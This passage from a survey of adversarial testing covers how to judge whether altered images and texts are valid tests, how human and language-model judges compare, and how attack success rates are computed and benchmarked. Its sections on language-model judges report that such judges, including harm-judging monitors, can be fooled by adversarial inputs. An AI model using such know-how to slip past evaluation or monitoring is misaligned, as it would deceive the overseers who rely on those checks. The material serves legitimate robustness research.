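| Power-grid photographs | 6,493 | 54.2% | 19.5% (about 1,270) | 43.0% (about 2,790) |
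| CIFAR-10 | 1,574 | 80.7% | 48.8% (about 770) | 82.1% (about 1,290) |

These accuracies include the images that people labelled, which all count as correct. Where people labelled the most images, HiL-TV decided only 18% by itself and got about 94% of those right. The result is more impressive at the 19.5% setting for the power-grid photographs, where HiL-TV decided four-fifths of the images and got about 95% right. The percentages labelled by people are high for CIFAR-10 partly because the dataset is small, so a few hundred labels make up a large share of it.

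Real labelling would involve more mistakes and disagreements than these experiments did. They simulated the person with stored, error-free labels, and Ghobari and colleagues had removed the 13% of power-grid images on which the labellers disagreed. The experiments also tested weather effects and ordinary distortions, not images from a search for label flips. Such a search can produce unusual images that the validator has never encountered.

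Even so, HiL-TV is better than reconstruction error for a tester with thousands of similar images to check, because it learns the condition the tester cares about. If the labels record whether the correct class has changed, HiL-TV learns to predict that.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, so a tester could ask it which digit or object an image shows. Recent studies have used such models for related tasks, but they do not establish whether the models would name the same class as people do on adversarial images.

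*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as a jury to judge the realism of altered images. Agreement between them was moderate (kappa 0.37 to 0.69). Gemini accepted the most real images (99.4%) but the fewest altered ones (43.8%). No people judged the images, so we can't tell whether Gemini was too strict or the others too lenient. The paper argues that automatic judges are repeatable and that people make mistakes too, but it recommends using the judges' scores only to rank methods.

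High agreement with people would not be enough to show that a validator works, either. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, studied a model that rated photographs and paintings while playing the part of particular viewers. For photographs, it predicted people's average ratings more accurately without the viewer descriptions, so good agreement with a human panel didn't show that it was imitating those viewers. Ratings are not class labels, but the argument also applies to validators, whose 78% agreement no longer looked good when compared with accepting everything.

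A judge of this kind is also a classifier, so images that fool the classifier under test may also fool the judge. Before letting a model replace the human assessors, I would want to test it on images whose labels people have already changed or preserved, such as those of Tramèr and colleagues.

Cruder measures may be enough for choosing a generator's settings. Weissl and colleagues ranked HyNeA's settings by human ratings of realism and by FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. But FID scores a whole set, so it can't be used to identify which individual images to discard.

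### Do unrealistic images matter?

Researchers who test systems for ordinary use have little interest in images that no camera would produce. Weissl and colleagues argue that small pixel changes rarely correspond to realistic failures. Ghobari and colleagues add that such tests use up the testing budget on errors that will never occur and leave real faults undetected.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) extends this view by starting from a written requirement instead of a label, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The tool uses a diffusion model to change something irrelevant to the requirement, such as the other vehicle's colour, and checks whether the system still meets the requirement. A vision-language model then looks for features that the failures have in common. Here, changing the colour to blue, green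 or teal consistently caused failures, and the testers had not listed teal. This finding is more useful to an engineer than a list of altered pixels. The method still depends on the diffusion model leaving the distance and the lane unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues assume that an attacker designs inputs to fool the classifier. They want the classifier to agree with people on every input that people can label, including inputs that would never arise naturally, because an attacker can submit those too.

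These positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a test. To predict failures in ordinary use, a tester needs images that keep their label and look like what the system will encounter, which may be quite different from the training data. SmartInside AI wanted images with snow because its Korean photographs didn't show Canadian winters. A validator that rejects everything unfamiliar could discard the most useful tests.

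Security testing depends on the label and usually doesn't require a realistic image. The image needs to stay close to the seed only if someone might look at it and become suspicious. If nobody looks, it may not even need to be recognisable. A pattern that people see as noise would still be a serious problem if it made a face-recognition system unlock a door.

Verifiers need a distance limit because a solver can't compute what people see in an image. A tester can choose a limit and then have people label the images within it that look most different from the originals, preferably ones that someone has deliberately tried to make look like another class. If people's labels differ from the original ones, the limit is too wide for that dataset, even if other papers have used it.

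Unrecognisable images are useful too if the system should reject them. A square-root function for real numbers should return an error for −4, and its developers would test that. A classifier with a validator in front of it needs the same kind of test, where the expected output is a rejection instead of a class.

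## When is a generated text a valid test?

Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a film review. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, although many readers would also find the new wording more favourable. In another of the paper's examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched to negative, as most people would.

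### Why "good" and "bad" are neighbours

Generators try to prevent such reversals by requiring that the vectors of the old and new text lie close together. But models learn these vectors largely by predicting words from their surroundings, and opposites have similar surroundings. Suppose a small collection of texts contains these counts:

| Word | "a ___ film" | "the acting was ___" | "a ___ sauce" |
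|---|---|---|---|
| good | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| bad | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| tasty | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If we use each row as the word's vector, "good" and "bad" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while "good" and "tasty" have a similarity of only 0.25. The vectors record where people use a word, which is weak evidence of whether they use it to praise or to complain.

Real sentence encoders have a milder form of the problem. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare whole texts. "This movie is so good" had a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty", so no threshold can accept "tasty" and reject "bad". TextFooler's word vectors are better in this respect because their makers pushed opposites apart, but "riveting" and "baffling" still passed.

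### Label, meaning and naturalness

A tester may want the correct label to stay the same, the meaning to stay the same, or the text to read as if a person wrote it. A text can meet any one of these demands and fail another:

- One review complained of "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses that sentence. People still gave the whole review the most negative rating possible, because the rest of it was damning. The label survived and the meaning didn't.
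- Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning. If the classifier's task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, it changes the correct label.
- "A hu ge influx" has the label and meaning of "a huge influx", but it looks like a mistake.

Which demands matter depends on what the test is for:

| Test | Same label | Same meaning | Reads as if a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | yes | no | only to predict failures in ordinary use |
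| Spam filter | yes | yes, for the offer or request | only as far as the recipient must trust the message |
| Tolerance of bad grammar | yes | only as far as the label depends on it | yes, including its errors |

A review altered to praise the music instead of the acting can still test a sentiment classifier. A spammer has less freedom to change the text, because an advertisement that no longer mentions the product is useless even if it gets past the filter. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, add that a phishing email in strange English may make its target suspicious. But Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document, know that someone has altered it, and only care that they can still read it.

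A test of tolerance for bad grammar should use errors that people make. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool, on 3,115 texts from TextFooler and a genetic attack. Errors like "can't compares" appeared 328 times in the altered texts and 25 times in the originals. Errors like "want to knew" appeared 123 times in the altered texts and twice in the originals. A classifier that fails on "want to knew" may still handle the mistakes of real writers well.

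### Setting thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on altered texts into four kinds, which they illustrate with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not introduce errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the two texts must share most of their characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
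- **Non-suspicion:** the text must look unaltered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee".

To decide how strict the semantic constraint should be, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum similarity between word vectors at 0.9. They report that TextFooler used 0.5, although its own paper gives 0.7. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was unchanged (4 on a scale from 1 to 5).

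When people are asked how "similar" two texts are, they give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues therefore asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning.

TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler that uses the same search but adds LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. The table shows results against BERT. SNLI and MNLI are datasets for the same task.

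| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Success, TFAdjusted without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

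The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points on every dataset.

Some of the lost flips may have been valid, because a similarity threshold strict enough to stop most bad replacements also stops many good ones. TFAdjusted's 10.6% on MR is the success rate of one cautious attack, so the share of reviews with some valid flip could be much higher.

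### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Morris and colleagues studied two attacks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues studied nine, all of which replace or insert words. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews of films and businesses. Each person read five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order, labelled the sentiment of each, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later in the survey, participants compared altered texts with their originals.

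| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (genetic) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
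| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

BAE's and CLARE's texts raised less suspicion than most, but people labelled them little more accurately than by guessing, presumably because the masked language models that supply their words often propose ones with the opposite meaning. Texts from Kuleshov's attack kept their label almost as often as unaltered texts, but nearly two-thirds looked suspicious.

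It is tempting to call the other 28.14% of the altered texts invalid, as Dyrmishi and colleagues come close to doing. But people also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for a difference of only 17 percentage points. What this difference means depends on how the attacks did their damage. Suppose they reversed the sentiment of a share r of the texts, and people make errors at the same rate on reversed texts as on others. Then

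0.8878·(1 − r) + 0.1122·r = 0.7186,

which gives r = 0.22. If the damaged texts instead became so unclear that people guessed, 0.5 takes the place of 0.1122 and the share rises to 0.44. For IGA, the gap to unaltered texts is only 1.3 points, so there is no good evidence that it changed labels at all.

The suspicion rate needs the same correction, since people also suspected 21.43% of the unaltered texts. Averaging their accuracy on altered and unaltered texts gives 69.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In Morris and colleagues' smaller study of TextFooler on MR, the figure was 69.2%, and TFAdjusted reduced it to 58.8%. The 60.33% suspicion rate for altered texts may be somewhat high for typical attacks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, although the accuracy of people's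 labels did not depend on it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, but these two groups were probably swapped. The form asked whether the text *respects* the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant no errors. If so, people were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar, as one would expect. Reading the answers this way also explains why CLARE seemed to have the most errors when people saw its texts alone and the fewest new ones when they saw the originals too.

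### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

Testers can also generate many texts and have people discard the invalid ones. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used this method to build AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts for five language tasks. Five people labelled each candidate, and it stayed in the collection only if at least four of them chose the original text's label.

About 90% of the candidates from automatic attacks were left out of the collection. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80% of the candidates before anyone saw them, either because the text did not fool two further models or because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Of the texts that people reviewed, about 30 to 40% were rejected because reviewers did not agree enough on a label, and another 20 to 30% because the label they agreed on differed from the original. Wang and colleagues describe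 the excluded candidates as invalid or ambiguous, but a text that fools only one model can be a valid test of that model.

The agreement rule also rejects some unaltered texts. To qualify, annotators had to label at least 85% of a set of training examples correctly. Five people who just meet that standard and make independent mistakes would give fewer than four correct labels to about one unaltered text in six. A strict rule makes sense for building a clean collection, but the share of texts it rejects is higher than the share of bad tests.

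TextBugger, which mostly introduces misspellings, did best. On film reviews, agreement before filtering was 0.50 (Fleiss' kappa) for TextBugger and 0.20 for TextFooler. People can work out the intended word more easily from a misspelling than from a wrong word, so misspellings are a good choice when only the label matters, but not when the text must look normal or pass through a spelling checker first.

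### Can people write better ones?

If automatic attacks choose unsuitable words, people might choose better ones. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to alter 170 IMDb reviews one word at a time, preserving meaning and grammar, while they watched how the classifier's output changed. Other people then rated the altered reviews.

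| Source | Label flipped | Sentiment kept, among flips | Queries per sentiment-preserving flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed very few queries, but they kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs. The sentiment survived in 90% of their attempts that failed to flip the label, compared with 58% of those that flipped it. Many of these flips apparently reflected a real change in sentiment. Among the texts that flipped the label and kept the sentiment, those written by people were not significantly more natural than those from any of the four programs.

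In Mozes and colleagues' study, 82% of the texts that BAE altered to flip the classifier's prediction kept their original sentiment, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the original label to only 55.4%. Text length probably explains much of the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, and one wrong word matters less in a long review. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per text, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

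### Success rates corrected by readers

Herel and colleagues used human judgement to correct the reported success rate. For each TextFooler setting, they took 100 texts whose labels the attack had flipped and asked five people whether each still had a similar meaning to its original. They multiplied the reported success rate by the share of texts judged similar. On MR, TextFooler flipped 96.4% of the labels and 43 of the 100 texts were judged similar, which gives a corrected rate of 41.5%.

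They also replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with their own encoder, SPE, which averages the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. Because these classifiers must separate "good" from "bad" to classify correctly, SPE lowers the similarity of those two sentences from 0.90 to 0.63, while it gives "good" and "tasty" a similarity of 0.95.

| Dataset | Usual encoder, reported | Usual encoder, corrected | SPE, reported | SPE, corrected |
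|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| MR | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

The corrected 41.5% on MR is about four times TFAdjusted's success rate, which supports the suspicion that strict thresholds discard many usable texts. The comparison is rough because the two studies attacked different models, and Herel and colleagues accepted any average score of at least 2.5 out of 4.

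On Yelp, only eight of the 100 texts passed with the usual encoder. Yet in Mozes and colleagues' study, also of long reviews, 93% of TextFooler's flips kept their sentiment. The studies used different datasets, but they also measured different things, and a review can lose many details and still be a complaint. The corrected rates are therefore probably too low for a sentiment test, but they are closer to what a tester needs for a spam test.

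SPE improves most on Yelp, where its corrected rate is five times as high. One of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, so on that dataset SPE is partly a second sentiment classifier that helps determine whether the label has changed. This is useful, but it resembles a pseudo-oracle more than a general measure of meaning. SPE may do less well on tasks for which it has no matching classifier.

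### Language models as judges

Having five readers judge each text is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. *Q-FAKER*, a 2025 paper presenting an attack, used both ChatGPT and four people to assess the generated texts. The people answered separate questions about label, meaning and naturalness.

Guo and colleagues did something similar for LBA, the hard-label attack that repairs a text after flipping its label. They asked GPT-4o to label the texts LBA had made against BERT and to report whether it fully understood them. Ten volunteers labelled texts from two of the datasets.

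| Dataset | Unaltered texts, GPT-4o correct | LBA's texts, original label from GPT-4o | LBA's texts, original label from people | LBA's texts, "fully understood" by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 38.0% |
| AG | 89.4% | 87.4% | – | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | – | 32.4% |
| IMDb | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 68.0% |

LBA's changes barely affected the labels GPT-4o gave on the three datasets with longer texts, but about a quarter of the short MR reviews lost their original label. An AG news item can keep its label even when it no longer reads naturally, since a mangled article about football is still obviously about sport.

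The model's average scores are close to the volunteers', but this doesn't show that their scores match on individual texts. The two sets of texts were also different, because the volunteers' texts came from runs with more queries.

*Brittlebench* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of paraphrased questions with three people's ratings of the same questions. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o matched the people's rounded average 83% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.68. In a related check of altered questions, agreement between people had a weighted kappa of 0.71, so the model did about as well as a person might.

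These were mostly easy cases, however. The judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered questions, whereas texts from an adversarial search contain far more bad cases. *Brittlebench* also points out that agreement statistics become unreliable when nearly everything passes. If a person and a model each reject two of 100 texts, but different ones, they agree on 96 texts, yet kappa is slightly below zero because they never reject the same text.

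Judges can do much worse on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified labels to check models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In adversarial testing, the models' performance fell to nearly chance level, and they overstated how often attacks succeeded. Judging harm is a different task from comparing two reviews, but those judges also had to handle unusual inputs.

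An attack can also mislead the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models against 15 kinds of attack and found no model family that was robust to all of them. In one example, a tiny change to a text raised its score from 9.3 to 10.

The judge is more likely to be fooled when it resembles the classifier under test. Suppose 100 texts flip the classifier's prediction, people would give 70 of them their original label, and 30 of those 70 also fool the judge. The judge then assigns these 30 a new label, and the tester discards them. They may be the most important failures, because several models share them. LBA fooled a GPT-4o model on most MR reviews when that model was the target, so GPT-4o's 66.2% may understate how many of LBA's texts kept their label.

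Asking the judge about meaning instead of the label avoids part of the problem, because the judge can then see the original. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require a language model to judge that each version of a question follows from the other. A one-way check would let an attack change "the film is excellent" to "the film is good", because the second follows from the first but not the reverse.

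For attacks that try thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues use a cheap similarity score during the search and apply the judge only to the finished texts. This saves money and keeps the judge's errors from guiding the search. Another of their attacks includes the judge's verdict in the score that guides the search. That search can find texts that really are equivalent, but it can just as easily find texts that the judge wrongly accepts.

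*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. As with images, the sample should include altered texts that people say no longer have their original label. It should also include unaltered texts, to measure how often the judge wrongly reports that a label has changed.

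## How success rates are computed and compared

Suppose a tool tests a classifier on 100 labelled images. The classifier labels 80 of them correctly before the tool changes anything. The tool flips the predicted label on 64 images, 52 of them among the 80. People then look at those 52 and find that 39 still show the seed's class. A paper could summarize this run in at least five ways:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
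|---|---|---|
| Label-change rate | 64 / 100 | 64% |
| Attack success rate, usual definition | 52 / 80 | 65% |
| Attack success rate, counting images that were wrong from the start | (20 + 52) / 100 | 72% |
| Accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) | (80 − 52) / 100 | 28% |
| Valid success rate | 39 / 80 | 48.75% |

The 64% and 65% rates are close only by coincidence. The label-change rate includes 12 flips on images that the classifier had already misclassified, and some of those flips may have corrected the mistake.

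Accuracy under attack depends on how good the classifier was to begin with. Suppose a second classifier labels only 40 of the 100 images correctly and the tool flips 12 of those. Its accuracy under attack is also 28%, but the attack success rate is 30% instead of 65%. A reader who knows the accuracy on unchanged images can convert one figure into the other:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy on unchanged images)

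For the first classifier this gives 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%.

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Running the classifier on the 100 final images and counting all correct answers can overstate it. If five of the 12 flips on misclassified images happen to land on the right class, this count gives 33% instead of 28%.

Some tools produce many images per seed, so their success rate can also be computed per image. If the tool made 20 images for each of the 80 seeds and 160 of these 1,600 images flipped the label, its success rate per image would be 10%, even though it found a flip for 65% of the seeds.

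### Seeds, budgets and limits

Even papers that use the same formula often report rates that can't be compared, partly because some seeds are harder to attack than others. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that various kinds of attack need more queries for images far from the decision boundary, so a sample with many images near the boundary makes any tool look good. Sample size matters too, since a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way on 80 seeds and about 3 on 1,000.

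A success rate means very little without a perturbation budget, because a larger budget can only make flips easier to find. On the small network's seed, (0.6, 0.3), a perfect tool fails at an L∞ budget of 0.08 and succeeds at 0.09. The distance measure can matter even more. DeepConcolic, for example, had very different results under L∞ and L0 limits.

Papers also limit the number of queries and often report the average number per success. This average can make the better tool look worse. Suppose tool A flips 50 of 80 seeds with 100 queries each, and tool B flips the same 50 with 100 queries each and the other 30 with 900 each. B's average is 400 queries and A's is 100, although B does at least as well on every seed. If the limit is 1,000 queries and each failure counts as 1,000, the averages over all 80 seeds become 437.5 for A and 400 for B.

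A query limit doesn't count the work a tool does between queries. SEP-Attack, for example, makes very few queries but spends minutes per review searching on other models. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that evaluations of black-box attacks should include this local running time, and they find that some attacks could reach notably higher success rates when it is included. A time limit covers this work, but the results then also depend on the hardware and the quality of the code.

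Random restarts can greatly raise an attack's success rate. If a single start has a 20% chance of succeeding on a seed, the chance that at least one of ten independent starts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Two papers' success rates are therefore not comparable if one paper allows ten starts and the other allows one, even if both call the attack PGD.

### Access, target models and tuning

A tool that reads gradients gets more information from each query than one that sees only labels, so comparing them at an equal number of queries is unfair to the label-only tool. Treating a hard-label result as the classifier's true robustness is also a mistake. A public leaderboard once ranked defended classifiers by their accuracy under the hard-label attack RayS, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that its figures tended to be too high, even compared with those in the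 defenders' own papers.

Any tool can look effective if its target model is easy to fool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training to below 10%. Flipping 99% of the labels on such a model is therefore little evidence that a new generator is better than older ones. Success rates also depend on the target's architecture. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

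Tuning a tool on the test seeds inflates its measured success rate. If developers try 20 settings, each with a true success rate of 65% and each on its own sample of 80 seeds, the best will typically score about 75% by luck alone. The effect is smaller if all settings run on the same seeds, because their results then tend to rise and fall together. Choosing the settings on one set of seeds and reporting the rate on another avoids this inflation.

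Researchers as a group can also end up tuning their attacks to a few models. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers kept testing new L∞ attacks on the same two defended models per dataset, and that some attacks may already have overfitted to them. Using only default settings avoids this kind of tuning, but it puts a tool at a disadvantage if its defaults suit different images.

### Comparing two tools on the same seeds

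If two tools run on the same seeds, it is possible to compare them seed by seed instead of comparing two averages. Suppose tool A flips 52 of 80 labels (65%) and tool B flips 44 (55%). If the tools had used two separate samples of 80 seeds, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it would be weak evidence that A is better. With shared seeds, the same totals can come from very different results:

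| | Both flip | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 43 | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| Case 2 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 14 |

In case 1, A wins nine of the ten seeds on which the tools differ. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Hong and colleagues used to compare PyCT with differential evolution. In case 2, A wins 22 seeds and B wins 14, and equally good tools would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

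Pairing helps in case 1 because most of the variation comes from the seeds. Both tools succeeded on 43 seeds and both failed on 27, so these 70 seeds don't help determine which tool is better. In separate samples, such seeds would add noise to both averages.

In the table, running both tools also flips 53 labels in case 1, only one more than A alone, and 66 in case 2. The averages don't show this difference. A tester with time to run both would gain a lot from B in case 2, even though B has the lower success rate.

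### When a search finds nothing

In the invented run, 28 images kept their correct label. This shows only that the classifier's accuracy under the worst allowed change is at most 28%, since another tool might flip some of those 28. If a verifier then proves that no change within the budget can flip 20 of them, the accuracy is between 20% and 28%.

Attacks sometimes miss flips that exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten 8 from the MNIST test set on which PGD found no flip within an L∞ budget of 0.1. A mixed-integer solver found one within the same budget, which the classifier labelled a 2. The flip was in a corner of the allowed region that PGD's steps didn't reach. The problem can also affect accuracy measured over many images. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation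 of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked ReLU networks without gradient descent and obtained accuracies similar to or significantly lower than those under PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

Such failures can even be built on purpose. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to give wrong answers at 206 chosen points and to withstand attacks almost everywhere else. It used them to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof, and found bugs in three well-known ones, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

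### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a rescaled margin that doesn't change if a developer multiplies all the scores by 10,000. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the scores, so it can still work when misleading gradients make the others fail. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip, and the classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of images still classified correctly after all four.

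RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to defended classifiers. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on the two CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. AutoAttack has no step size to tune. The organizers exclude three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those whose outputs are random, and those that solve an optimization problem for every input. If AutoAttack flags a result as possibly unreliable, they run further attacks designed for that classifier. If someone else's attack reduces a classifier's accuracy further, they publish the lower figure too.

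In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 186 models on the leaderboard. The last column below gives the attack success rate, calculated from the two averages with the formula from the invented run.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean accuracy, unchanged images | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% |
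| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% |

With the budget of 8/255, AutoAttack lowers average accuracy by about 34 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The success rates differ by 13 points because the CIFAR-100 models classified fewer images correctly before the attack.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ budget classifies 93.6% of unchanged images correctly and 75.28% under attack, an attack success rate of about 20%. The 2021 leader scored 92.23% and 66.58%, an attack success rate of 28%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's analysis date from 2024, so current defences may be better than the leaderboard shows. Bunzel mainly objects that papers on robust models rarely report the drawbacks of robustness. The best CIFAR-10 classifier without robust training reaches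 99.5% on unchanged images, 5.9 points more than the most robust one.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are so conspicuous that even simple detectors catch almost all of AutoAttack's images, and that the attack becomes less effective at higher resolutions. The first objection matters when evaluating a deployed system that includes a detector, but not when evaluating the classifier alone.

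Nobody checks the labels of the attacked images. The organizers assume that the budgets are small enough to leave the correct class unchanged, which is probably true for most photographs. The leaderboard also has no verifiers. RobustBench accepts classifiers that come with proofs but ranks them by how well they withstand the attacks.

### AttackBench

*AttackBench* ranks attacks, unlike RobustBench, which ranks classifiers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, then ran a selection of them on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both ordinary runs and gradient calculations. The software counts the passes itself and records the best image the attack found. Many attacks return their last image instead, which may be worse.

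Cinà and colleagues avoid choosing a single budget. For each image, they record the distance at which an attack flips the label and then plot how accuracy falls as the budget grows. An attack that finds closer flips has a smaller area under this curve. For comparison, they construct an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the closest flip that any of the tested attacks found. An attack's score is

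(box − its area) / (box − ideal area),

where the box is the accuracy on unchanged images times the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero.

For example, suppose a classifier gets two images right, and the closest known flips are at distances 0.1 and 0.2. The box has an area of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Under the ideal attack, accuracy is 100% up to 0.1 and 50% from there to 0.2, so the area under the curve is 0.15. An attack that finds flips at 0.15 and 0.2 has an area of 0.175. It removes 0.025 from the box, while the ideal attack removes 0.05, so its score is 0.025/0.05, or 50%.

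These scores can differ widely between attacks with almost the same success rate. With no limit on L∞ distance, the fast gradient sign method flipped 97.6% of the CIFAR-10 labels but scored 62.9%, while APGD_t, a version of AutoAttack's PGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn, flipped 100% and scored 97.6%. The success rates count an image that was misclassified from the start as a flip at distance 0, the convention that gave 72% in the invented run. For L0 distance, σ-zero was the best attack, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

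Different implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores. AutoAttack's PGD scored 97% under L∞ on ImageNet in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code, which used a different loss. On CIFAR-10 under L1 distance, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the second gap to restarts, which help when passes are unlimited. ART used five random starts instead of one, so under the fixed limit it ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets.

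No attack matched the ideal attack, so a tester should run more than one. *AttackBench* (2025), the published version, also recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

The ideal attack combines the results of the attacks tested, so it misses any closer adversarial input that they all miss. On the small network, an attack that stops at distance 0.1 would score 100% if no other attack found anything closer, although the nearest input that changes the classification is at 0.083. A solver could supply the true distance for small networks, but *AttackBench* covers only gradient attacks, not symbolic tools or gradient-free searches. It also doesn't have people inspect the images.

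### BlackboxBench

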